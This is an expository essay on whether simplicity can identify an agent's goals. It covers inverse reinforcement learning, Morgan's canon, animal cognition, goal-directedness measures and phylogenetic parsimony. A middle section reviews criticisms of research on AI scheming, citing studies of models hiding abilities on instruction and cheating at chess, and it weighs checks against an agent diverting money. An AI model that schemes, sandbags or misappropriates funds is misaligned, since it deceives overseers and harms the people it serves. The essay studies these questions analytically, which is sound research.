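Measures that count running time don't remove the problem either. The pair with no goal runs as fast as the policy because its planner ignores the reward. The rule-following pair is slower because its planner has to run the policy once for every available act to find the one that scores 1. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this with a planner that reads the reward's source code, finds the policy in it and runs it once. Limiting only the length of the reward would favour the zero reward, and limiting only the planner would favour the rule-following pair. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows a hybrid that follows a fixed rule in some situations and maximises a rule-following reward in the others.

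Propositions 7 and 8 are sound, but they do not show that an observer who prefers short descriptions will choose a degenerate pair. That would require the sensible pair to be longer than the degenerate ones. If the constant c is 50 and the sensible pair is shorter than a degenerate pair by the full 50 bits, Solomonoff's weighting makes the sensible pair about a quadrillion times as probable. The NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft made a related complaint that the constant could be large and that the result would mean more with an upper limit on it.

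### Whether the sensible pair is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, at least for human beings (Conjecture 9). They cannot prove this because "sensible" means agreeing with human judgement about what is rational, and nobody has a formal definition of that.

They give three arguments. First, human irrationality is intricate, and a full account of someone's planner would have to quantify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, a sensible pair contains information that the behaviour does not, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently, and some people reverse their verdict on a choice after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists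 have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

Kokotajlo, who gave the example of the donor, replies that the same reasoning would condemn Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws that turn those conditions into everything that follows. Here too there are degenerate pairs, such as an empty beginning with a law that this exact history happens, or the whole history as initial conditions with a law that does nothing. Both pairs can be written using the true theory to generate the history, so they are nearly as short as that theory. The true theory is also complicated, it contains information that the bare history lacks, and physicists have not finished finding it. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

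Kokotajlo also points out that the sensible pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. This is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove, and their three arguments do little to exclude it. Human biases may be intricate, but so is human behaviour, and the intricacy counts against the sensible pair only if some shorter program produces the same behaviour. Nor does the extra information in a pair show that a shorter program exists, because even the shortest program that produces the policy, whose length is by definition the policy's description length, contains information that the policy lacks.

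Armstrong answers this last point by comparing the two hypotheses to compressed files. One unpacks into a picture of the person's behaviour. The other unpacks into the same picture and a second one, which shows the person's bias in every situation. If the second picture is at all independent of the first, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, since the second picture would add almost nothing to the file's size if the sensible pair were the shortest program that produces the first. Armstrong concedes that this is possible, but says there would then have to be a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

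That failure is weak evidence about the answer's length. If Kokotajlo is right, the recipe fits in one sentence: find the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and read the planner and the reward off it. No computer can carry out such a search in general, so people could fail to find the answer even if it were short. But Kokotajlo's hypothesis has no direct support, and he himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many components and no obvious division into a planner and a reward. Conjecture 9 is therefore open, and it may hold for people but not for some machines. If engineers wrote an explicit delivery reward and a route-finder with a bug, the shortest program for the robot's behaviour could easily resemble what they wrote.

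### Where the comparison with physics fails

Armstrong has a better answer to the comparison with physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions, so no observation will ever favour one over the other, and it does no harm to use either. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead to vastly different outcomes if someone programs a machine to maximise them. A reader's comment on the piece gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Perhaps they would rather not drink coffee and do so out of weakness. Or perhaps they want heroin, as they would probably show if they tried it, and are mistaken to abstain. With suitable assumptions about the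 person's irrationality, both accounts fit everything the person does.

Kokotajlo replies that scientists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether a war would have followed if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A degenerate physics, whose only law is that the actual history happens, answers such questions badly. Under that law, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes looks harmless. But physicists can rule out such a law by testing it on other starting conditions. An observer of human behaviour already has the policy for every situation, including hypothetical ones, and still cannot separate the planner from the reward, because the planner has only ever worked on one reward. People who study AI agents may be better placed, since they can give an agent different instructions and see which faults persist,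 provided that the instructions actually change its goal.

Armstrong's remaining point does not depend on Conjecture 9. Even if the sensible pair is shorter than every degenerate one, the length of its reversal is within c bits of its own. Kokotajlo answers that anyone can add a pair of cancelling reversals to a theory in any field. This is true, but in physics the result is harmless. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge without changing any prediction or machine design. But an owner who swaps the sign of the robot's reward and then helps the robot get more of it will stop all deliveries. Simplicity can favour one sign by at most the length of a few symbols, and the choice of language determines which sign that is.

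An observer can determine the reward's sign with an assumption unrelated to simplicity, for example that a planner usually gets more reward than random choice would. Most of the robot's trips are on quiet days, so the delivery reward passes this test, while the zero reward and both reversals fail. The rule-following reward also passes, but the observer can exclude it by assuming that the reward depends on where the robot ends up and not on how crowded the aisles were. This leaves only the delivery reward in the simplified example, but in the full warehouse, where travel time matters, "stay near the charger" is again a possible goal.

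Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. Armstrong grants that two bits of information would exclude all the degenerate pairs, but he expects slightly less degenerate pairs to take their place. He thinks an observer who kept going until those were excluded too would have specified the sensible pair by hand. Nobody has shown how many assumptions this would take for an AI system.

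The system's internal workings could supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is betting confidently. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has persuaded her that he will win. These opposite rewards lead to the same act. Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. But they would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning.

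### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Other ambiguities in IRL remain even when the observer knows the planner, but they are milder because further observation can resolve some of them. Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which covers changes of units and constant rewards and which no experiment can resolve, from experimental ambiguity, which arises when two different goals lead to the same acts in one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y that lies on some of the routes. A new maze in which x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four can reveal the value of y, because an agent that values y enough will stop there.

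An observer who can design any environment needs few of them to work out an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first give the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until they have found its best state and its worst. They then offer it a choice between each other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because all the states can share the same experiments, this takes about 27 environments for 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real observers have less freedom. When Amin and Singh limited themselves to moving walls in a grid of 100 squares, the best result from a single maze still had an error of more than 5 for some square, where the highest reward was 10, though repeated experiments reduced the error.

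Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that favour better acts without always choosing them. If an environment has n states and k acts, the reward function has n × k entries, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the act probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers remain free. For the robot with two situations and two acts, the observer learns two numbers and needs four. A second environment or discount factor adds more equations and, if it differs enough from the first, determines the reward except for an added constant.

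Another ambiguity arises when the reward can depend on an act's outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists every change to a reward that leaves a given kind of behaviour the same. One such change moves reward between an act's possible outcomes while keeping the average constant. Suppose the side aisle leads to the dock three times in four and to the charger otherwise. A reward of 1 for the dock and 0 for the charger averages 0.75, and so does a reward of 0 for the dock and 3 for the charger. If a new barrier reverses the odds, the averages become 0.25 and 2.25, and an observer who chose the wrong reward may predict the wrong route.

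*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for standard models of behaviour, these ambiguities are harmless while the environment stays the same, but that this is not guaranteed in a new environment, even one that differs only slightly. Bellot and colleagues study related limits on predicting agents. Restricting the reward can help. A reward that depends only on the situation and the action cannot be shifted between outcomes. If only one transition in the environment earns any reward, the adjustments that Rawat and Rust described also disappear. In that case, an extreme form of parsimony does identify the goal, provided the true reward is that simple.

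These results all depend on knowing the planner. Skalse and Abate show that a method that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption, so systematic mistakes can look like preferences. Adding more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores its reward can also have a rule for every new environment.

Recent work has mostly replaced one assumption about the planner with another. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate consider agents that, as is often true of people, do not discount the future at a constant rate. They find that IRL generally cannot recover enough of such an agent's reward to identify the policy that would serve it best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the observed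 person's policy stays fixed and considers someone who is still learning. An observer could then treat behavior that fades with practice as a mistake, but only by assuming that the person is getting better at pursuing the same goal.

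## The case for attributing no goal until the evidence requires it

Both observers of the warehouse robot assume that it wants something. Armstrong and Mindermann used their pair with no goal only as a step in a proof, but some researchers defend a related idea as good scientific method. They think observers should explain behaviour without goals, or with the least demanding psychology that works, until the evidence rules this out. This is also an appeal to parsimony, but it favours attributing fewer or simpler mental states. Psychologists who study animals have argued about it for more than a century.

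### Morgan's canon

In the 1890s Lloyd Morgan published his canon, the rule against explaining an act by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. For example, his dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first done this by accident and later made a habit of it, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) argue in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* that Morgan's case for his canon rested on two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So a dog that could reason about latches could also learn from lucky accidents. If such learning already gets the dog everything it needs, reasoning would add nothing, and evolution would not have produced it. Clatterbuck and Sober aim to explain this argument, not to defend it.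 One weak point is that observers may never have seen the situations in which reasoning would help.

Many psychologists later treated Morgan's canon as a version of Ockham's razor. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, shows that Morgan rejected this reading. Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and pointed out that an earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages. He thought people too readily attributed clever behaviour to reasoning because that was often the simpler explanation.

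Morgan's argument does not transfer easily to AI. Language models don't acquire abilities in the order he assumed. For example, some models that could reason through complex problems miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks longer than a letter. Developers also train a single model on a very wide range of material, so a capacity that adds nothing to the behaviour we are watching may have been useful elsewhere in training.

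### Silence and denial

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Ockham's razor distinguishes two rules that people often confuse. Someone following the razor of silence doesn't assert an unneeded cause, while someone following the razor of denial asserts that the cause is absent.

Suppose an engineer finds a set of steering rules that predicts every trip the warehouse robot makes. If she applies the razor of silence, she says the robot follows these rules and leaves open whether it also has a goal. This is always safe, because "it follows the rules" cannot be less probable than "it follows the rules and has a goal". If she applies the razor of denial, she says the robot follows the rules and has no goal. Whether that is likely depends on how often machines with such rules also have goals. If four in five do, she is probably wrong, even though the rules predict every trip without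 assuming a goal.

Morgan's evolutionary argument, if it works, supports denying that animals have higher faculties, and the encyclopedia reads his canon that way. He wrote that scientists should not assume higher faculties until they have good reasons, which sounds like withholding judgment, but he also concluded that animals probably do not reason. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks Morgan only wanted researchers to consider other fair interpretations before accepting the obvious one. A Quaker gun is a log that looks like a cannon from a distance, so it makes advancing soldiers hesitate but cannot hurt them.

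An AI developer who reports finding no evidence that a model has goals of its own takes no position on whether it has any. Saying that the model has no such goals is a further claim, which needs its own support.

### Whether chimpanzees read minds

In experiments by Melis and colleagues in 2006, a person took food away when they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it. The chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways the person could not see. Some psychologists concluded that chimpanzees form beliefs about what people see. Sceptics, including Daniel Povinelli, replied that the animals may only have learned which human behaviour to watch for, such as a face turned towards the food.

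Both sides of this dispute agree that chimpanzees can keep track of behaviour. The sceptics apply the razor of silence, saying that the experiments do not require a further ability to read minds. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call answered that the sceptics can explain any single experiment but need a different explanation for each, whereas mind reading explains them all. The sceptics' account therefore has fewer faculties but needs more explanations.

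Neither count settles the matter. A set of separately learned rules is improbable if each rule needs its own unlikely history, much as the stingy donor needed a separate excuse for each fact. But a chimpanzee that has lived among people for years may have had plenty of chances to learn all the rules. The mind-reading hypothesis needs only one process, but that process may be more complicated than any of the rules it replaces.

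The primatologist Frans de Waal appealed to another kind of parsimony, based on ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so out of empathy. He argued that the simplest history is that their common ancestor felt empathy and both species inherited it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Morgan's canon points out that requiring fewer evolutionary changes can mean accepting more mental processes, so the two kinds of parsimony can conflict. The human case also makes empathy in chimpanzees more probable without showing that it is highly probable.

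A language model shares no ancestor with us from which it could have inherited empathy. It resembles people because its developers trained it on what people wrote, and such training can reproduce a comforting sentence without the motive behind it. This link to human writing may still be some evidence about a model's motives, but how strong it is depends on what training produces, which we cannot learn from De Waal's reasoning about inheritance. His argument applies better to two models that developers made from the same original model. If one has an unusual trait, the other may well have inherited it too.

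### Criticisms of research on scheming

Another dispute about apes supplied a warning for people who study AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes sign language, and a chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and found from the recordings that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. In one of his longest sentences, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange, and he may simply have kept signing until he got it.

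Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming was repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They criticise the field for relying on anecdotes, running experiments without proper controls, not saying what would count as scheming, and describing models as if they had human intentions.

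Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls bears most directly on the choice between goals. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may only have been following instructions. Other studies gave models conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Wavering in this situation sounds alarming, while wavering between two desserts after conflicting advice would not, even though the two experiments have the same structure.

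In these cases the alternative explanation is usually a less worrying goal, since a model that follows instructions can still have the goal of following them. In other cases the alternative explanation is that the model made a mistake. Summerfield and colleagues draw an analogy with a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Only a repeated pattern of such calls would distinguish cheating from poor eyesight. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of cheating because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could just as well be a bad one.

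These criticisms concern work published by mid-2025, and Summerfield and colleagues praise some of it, including an Anthropic study that compared two almost identical conditions. They also say that scheming may well appear in future models, so they are withholding judgment rather than ruling it out. Their demand for controls does not depend on a general preference for explanations that attribute simpler minds. The encyclopedia's entry on Morgan's canon suggests a narrower rule, that researchers should first rule out explanations based on abilities they already know the animal has. Language models are known to follow instructions, so researchers have good reason to rule out that explanation first, whether or not it is the simplest.

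Their doubts about human language are a less convincing reason to attribute no goal. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. But if the actor had a real gun and stayed in character, we would want to know what the gangster wanted. Similarly, when an agent with access to real accounts plays a role, the role's goal may be the best guide to what the agent will do.

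### Whether passing a test can count for nothing

Some critics go further and hold that behaviour is evidence of a mental ability only if we already have a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. They point out that people attribute minds to many things, even very simple chatbots. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states the critics' rule in terms of probability and then argues against it.

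Let H be the claim that a system has some ability, such as understanding language, and let E be the claim that it passes a test. Let A be the claim that it has the feature the critics think matters, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. The rule says that passing tells us nothing on its own:

P(H | E) = P(H).

The critics also hold that passing supports the ability when the feature is present, that failing counts against the ability when the feature is absent, and that having the feature makes a pass more impressive. Rushing proves that these claims together imply

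P(A | not E) > P(A | E).

So a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. By this reasoning, a rubbish bin's failure to answer our questions is some reason to think it connects words to things.

For example, suppose that among systems with the feature, 80 percent of those that pass and 60 percent of those that fail have the ability. Among systems without the feature, 20 percent of those that pass and 10 percent of those that fail have it. In both groups, systems that pass are more likely to have the ability. Passing can make no difference overall only if the feature is less common among systems that pass than among those that fail. If 25 percent of the systems that pass and 50 percent of those that fail have the feature, then 35 percent of systems have the ability, whether they pass or fail.

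This is a strong objection to the claim that behaviour counts for nothing. Rushing thinks a weaker rule, that behaviour counts for very little, usually leads to the same trouble. But a sceptic who thinks the feature is rare can avoid it. Suppose 2 percent of passing systems and 1 percent of failing ones have the feature, and the ability is almost impossible without it. Suppose also that, among systems with the feature, 80 percent of those that pass and 40 percent of those that fail have the ability. Then the probability that a system has the ability is about 1.6 percent if it passes and 0.4 percent if it fails. Passing is evidence that the system has both the feature and the ability, but the sceptic can still doubt that it has either.

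Rushing advises considering how the behaviour might have come about, judging how probable each explanation is, and revising those probabilities when a system does something surprising. An observer who does this needs no special rule against attributing minds.

### Comparing "has a goal" with "has none"

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. An observer gives prior probabilities to both kinds of hypothesis and applies Bayes's theorem:

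P(agent | x) = w_A M_A(x) / [w_A M_A(x) + w_D M_D(x)].

Here x is the record of behaviour, w_A is the prior probability that the system is an agent, and w_D is the prior probability that it is a device. M_A(x) is the average probability of the record under the agent hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and M_D(x) is the same for the device hypotheses.

Suppose a mouse passes ten different junctions in a maze, each with two exits. If it is a device, it has a table listing a turn for each junction, and all 1,024 possible tables are equally probable. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of 16 squares, all equally probable, and takes the shortest route there. An observer starts by assigning a probability of one half to each kind of mouse.

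After three turns, two of the 16 squares might still fit, so M_A is 1/8. One table in eight fits, so M_D is also 1/8 and the observer has learned nothing about whether the mouse has a goal. If only one square fits after ten turns, M_A is 1/16 and M_D is 1/1,024, which makes the probability that the mouse is an agent about 98 percent. M_D is lower because the tables spread their probability over every possible series of turns, not because the observer penalised them for being complicated.

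Now suppose all ten turns were to the left, and the observer had given a tenth of the device probability to the rule "always turn left". M_D is then about 0.10, and the probability of an agent falls to 38 percent, so adding one rule to the list of devices has reversed the conclusion. The list of agents matters just as much because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an agent that is rewarded for following a rule behaves exactly like a device that follows it. The calculation can separate agents from devices only because the observer has decided which goals and planners to include and how probable they are.

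The measure that MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal's predictions, allowing for some mistakes, with those of random choice. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on one side, chosen at random each time, and goes towards the cheese on 80 percent of trials. The best prediction from the cheese goal gives that choice a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random choice. The score is

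0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. This method doesn't need a list of devices, but it can't be used to identify a device. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that could only turn left would get a perfect score for wanting cheese.

### Whether such scores are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard give several examples to support their view that such scores are not objective. In one, a maze contains no cheese, so every move serves the goal of reaching cheese equally well. Every mouse therefore scores zero, including one that would run straight to cheese if there were any. A score of zero thus supports withholding judgment about whether a mouse has the goal, but not denying that it does.

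Scores can also fail to distinguish wanting something from being able to get it. A mouse with no sense of smell may wander at random however much it wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure a system's abilities first and then ask how fully it uses them. Scoring is also harder when other agents are involved. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

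Their most serious problem is granularity. We can always add another condition to a goal, such as that the cheese must be fresh or that the mouse must get it today. If the new condition always holds in the experiment, the goals with and without it receive the same score. The mouse may even be looking for anything yellow, with no notion of cheese. The score can therefore show that the mouse is heading for something without showing which of many goals it has.

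Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find the answer by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can store the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace. This is weak evidence about larger systems. Arghal and colleagues had more success with their maze agent, but they examined its internal activity rather than its raw weights.

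Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on which goals and alternatives the observer considers. But two observers who agree on these will calculate the same score from the same record, so the score is still a fact about how well a stated goal predicts behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations without first deciding what the agents want.

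### The costs of denial and silence

Denying that a system has a mind can also be an error. De Waal used the term "anthropodenial" for refusing to credit animals with humanlike minds whatever they do. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, describes how critics explained the tool use of New Caledonian crows as instinct, then as conditioning, and then as a specialised adaptation, while the crows kept passing harder tests. Bumblebees that had watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target rolled the nearest ball instead, which simple copying would not predict. Each new explanation may be modest, but together they can make denying a mind more complicated than attributing one.

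Gilestro thinks the same is happening with claims that language models merely imitate. For example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Anyone who says the network only copies surface patterns now has to explain why it has that representation. But Gilestro is writing about intelligence. Evidence that a system represents its situation does not show that it has a goal, and he holds that a language model without further training or tools has no goals of its own.

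He also asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. If a model could pass every test and still lack "real" understanding, he argues, then that understanding makes no observable difference, and Ockham's razor counts against it. The same demand applies to people who attribute goals. Someone who says the warehouse robot "really" wants to deliver should be able to say how its behaviour or internal workings would differ if it did not.

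In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) add that parsimony can decide between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It is just predicting the next word" fits anything a language model might write, so it hardly helps us predict what the model will write. The hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe is less parsimonious, but it predicts success on many new tasks. A more specific deflationary hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, also makes a testable prediction, because small changes to a familiar problem should then mislead it. Models have given the standard answer to a well-known riddle about a surgeon even when the riddle had been changed so that the answer no longer fitted. An account without goals deserves to be taken seriously when it predicts failures like this.

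Withholding judgment about a system's goals has a drawback, because people often have to act before the evidence is clear. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that the danger of scheming justifies accepting weaker evidence for it. They reply that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how researchers judge the evidence. They are right about what researchers should believe, but even a small probability of scheming can justify a precaution.

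Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills and thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the agent has a goal that would lead it to divert money. The loss would be £500,000, and checks that would prevent it cost £5,000. Without the checks, the expected loss is £15,000, so the company should pay for them even though it thinks the agent probably has no such goal. The checks are worth their price at any probability above 1 percent. An adviser who says only that the evidence does not require such a goal has not told the company whether the probability is above 1 percent. The company can't settle this from the agent's record either if an honest agent and one waiting for a larger payment would both have paid every bill so far. It also needs some idea of how often the methods used to train the agent produce agents that would steal.

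## How biologists found out when parsimony agrees with likelihood

Evolutionary biologists have argued about parsimony since the 1960s, when they began to reconstruct the family trees of species by calculation. Their dispute has progressed further than most because they agree on how to measure simplicity and can calculate how probable the evidence would be if a given tree were correct.

### Counting the changes on a tree

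A family tree, or phylogeny, shows the order in which species split from their common ancestors. Biologists infer it from the species' traits, such as wings or the letter at a given position in their DNA. Those who use parsimony choose the tree that requires the fewest changes in these traits.

Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, gives an example with three species and twenty traits, all of which their common ancestor lacked. Only A has the first fifteen traits, A and B share the next four, and B and C share the last. If A and B are the closest relatives, each of their four shared traits could have appeared once, in an ancestor of those two alone. The trait that B and C share must then have changed twice, so the tree needs at least 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 changes. The tree that pairs B with C needs 24, and the tree that pairs A with C needs 25. Parsimony therefore pairs A with B, although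 B and C are far more alike, matching on sixteen of the twenty traits. Fifteen of those matches are the traits that only A has, which add one change each to every tree and so don't affect which tree parsimony chooses.

Maximum likelihood, the main rival to parsimony, selects the tree that makes the observed traits most probable under a model of how traits change. The rates of change are unknown, so biologists usually find the rates that make the data most probable for each tree, then compare the resulting probabilities.

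Sober describes a standing objection to each method. Likelihood requires a model of evolution that biologists may have little reason to believe. Parsimony appears to need no model, but its critics suspect that it relies on unstated assumptions.

### Felsenstein's four species

The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein made this suspicion precise by showing that parsimony is not always statistically consistent. A method is statistically consistent if it converges on the truth as data grow without limit. *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) describes a simple process of evolution in which parsimony converges on the wrong tree.

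The true tree of four species pairs A with B and C with D. Branches lead from one fork to A and B and from another fork to C and D, and a middle branch joins the forks. Each trait has two states, 0 and 1, and evolves independently of the others. On the branches to A and C, a trait has probability p of ending in a different state from the one it started in. On the other three branches, the probability is q. The probabilities could differ because A and C evolved faster than their relatives, for example.

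Only traits that split the species two against two affect which tree is most parsimonious, because any other trait needs the same number of changes on every tree. If A and B share one state while C and D share the other, the trait needs one change on the true tree and two on either of the others. The most parsimonious tree is therefore the one whose pairing appears in the most traits.

To find how often A and B match against C and D, suppose first that the trait changed on the middle branch, which has probability q. The pattern then appears if none of the four outer branches has a change, or if all of them do. If the trait did not change on the middle branch, the pattern appears only if A and B both changed while C and D did not, or the reverse. Adding these cases gives

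P_AB = q[(1 − p)²(1 − q)² + p²q²] + 2pq(1 − p)(1 − q)².

The same reasoning gives the probability that A and C share one state while B and D share the other. If the middle branch has no change, A and C must both change while B and D do not, or the reverse. If the middle branch has a change, A and D must both change while B and C do not, or the reverse.

 The total is

P_AC = (1 − q)[p²(1 − q)² + (1 − p)²q²] + 2pq²(1 − p)(1 − q).

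Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms leaves

P_AC − P_AB = (1 − 2q)(p² − q(1 − q)).

Felsenstein assumes that q is below one half, so the first bracket is positive. The false pairing of A with C is therefore more common than the true pairing whenever p² exceeds q(1 − q). The remaining pairing, A with D, is always less common than A with C.

When p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the pattern that supports the false tree appears in 12.4 percent of traits and the pattern that supports the true tree in 6.8 percent, so parsimony picks the false tree. When p falls to 0.2, the figures are 3.8 percent and 7.8 percent, and parsimony picks the true tree. With q still at 0.1, the two patterns are equally common at p = 0.3.

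Parsimony fails here because species more often share a trait by coincidence than through common ancestry. When p and q are both small, this happens roughly when p² exceeds q, meaning that two separate changes on the branches to A and C are more probable than a single change on the middle branch. Biologists draw branches with more change as longer, so they call this effect long-branch attraction. In these cases parsimony is positively misleading, because more data make it more likely to select the false tree. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the pattern that supports the false tree is more common than the one that supports the true tree in roughly nine out of ten samples of 100 traits, and in almost all samples of 1,000.

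This can happen even when change is rare. If q is 0.01, parsimony fails as soon as p reaches 0.1. This is consistent with Felsenstein's 1973 proof that parsimony and likelihood choose the same tree when change is rare enough, because that proof kept the ratio of p to q fixed while both shrank. If p is always ten times q, for example, parsimony is safe once q drops below 1/101. The rarer change is, the more unequal the rates must be for parsimony to fail.

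Maximum likelihood avoids the error in this example. It can fit a high rate of change to the branches that lead to A and C, and at that rate the two species would often match by chance. If the process model is right, maximum likelihood converges on the true tree whatever the values of p and q.

### How parsimony's defenders replied

Felsenstein did not claim to have refuted parsimony. He allowed that readers might find his conditions so extreme that they took the result as support for parsimony. He also admitted that biologists hardly ever sample independent traits that all follow one set of probabilities, and thought they would almost never have a process model they could believe. But he wanted methods to be justified, and wrote that "we must consider its methods guilty until proven innocent".

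The leading defender of parsimony was James Farris, who had devised a widely used version of it. In 1973 he had proved that the most parsimonious hypothesis also has the highest likelihood if the hypothesis includes the traits of many ancestors as well as the tree. Felsenstein answered that every new trait then adds a new set of unknown ancestral states. The number of unknowns grows as fast as the data, so more data need not bring the answer closer to the truth. Farris's likelihood method always chooses the same tree as parsimony, so it fails in the same cases.

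Farris and his allies, known as cladists, also argued that the most parsimonious tree explains the most and that the observations falsify it least. They took the idea of falsification from the philosopher Karl Popper. Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, rejects the falsification argument because a family tree doesn't logically rule out any combination of traits in living species. It can only make some combinations less probable, and how much less depends on the evolutionary process.

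In 1998 Mark Siddall, another cladist, produced an opposite case by putting the two long branches next to each other, so that the fast-changing species really were closest relatives. *Phylogeny of Five Taxa in the Felsenstein and Farris Zones* (Lam 2021) reports that parsimony recovered the true tree more than 95 percent of the time in Siddall's simulations, while likelihood often did much worse. Lam also proves that with four species and two-state traits, parsimony always converges on the true tree in this arrangement if q is at most one half.

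David Swofford and colleagues replied in 2001 that parsimony succeeds in Siddall's case because of the same bias that makes it fail in Felsenstein's. Suppose A and B are the fast pair, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 as before. A and B share one state while C and D share the other in 14.9 percent of traits, and A and C are paired against B and D in 4.3 percent. But nearly four fifths of the traits that pair A with B do so because both species changed separately. If the middle branch had no length, so that no pair was more closely related than any other, A and B would still be paired in 13.3 percent of traits and parsimony would still group them together. Likelihood allows for the possibility that many of these matches are coincidences, so it needs more traits to identify the right tree.

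The cladist Andrew Brower denies that statistical consistency matters when biologists choose a method. Siddall and Kluge (1997), in *Probabilism and Phylogenetic Inference*, had already objected that likelihood relies on probabilities based on frequencies, which are inappropriate for the particular events that make up history. In Felsenstein's example, parsimony usually goes wrong with only 100 traits, so the objection to parsimony does not depend on infinite data, although a consistent method can still be useless if it needs more traits than biologists have. The appeal to unique events is also weak, because a murder happens only once and detectives still ask how probable the evidence would be if each suspect had done it.

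### A process that makes the two methods agree

Felsenstein gave every trait the same probability of change on a given branch. Tuffley and Steel (1997), in *Links between maximum likelihood and maximum parsimony under a simple model*, instead gave each trait its own rate on each branch, unrelated to the rates of other traits. Biologists call this "no common mechanism". The only restriction the model keeps is that a trait changing on a given branch is equally likely to change to any of its other states.

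Under this model, parsimony and maximum likelihood always agree. Fischer and Thatte (2008), in *Revisiting an equivalence between maximum parsimony and maximum likelihood methods in phylogenetics*, state the theorem as

max P(S | T) = r^(−l − n).

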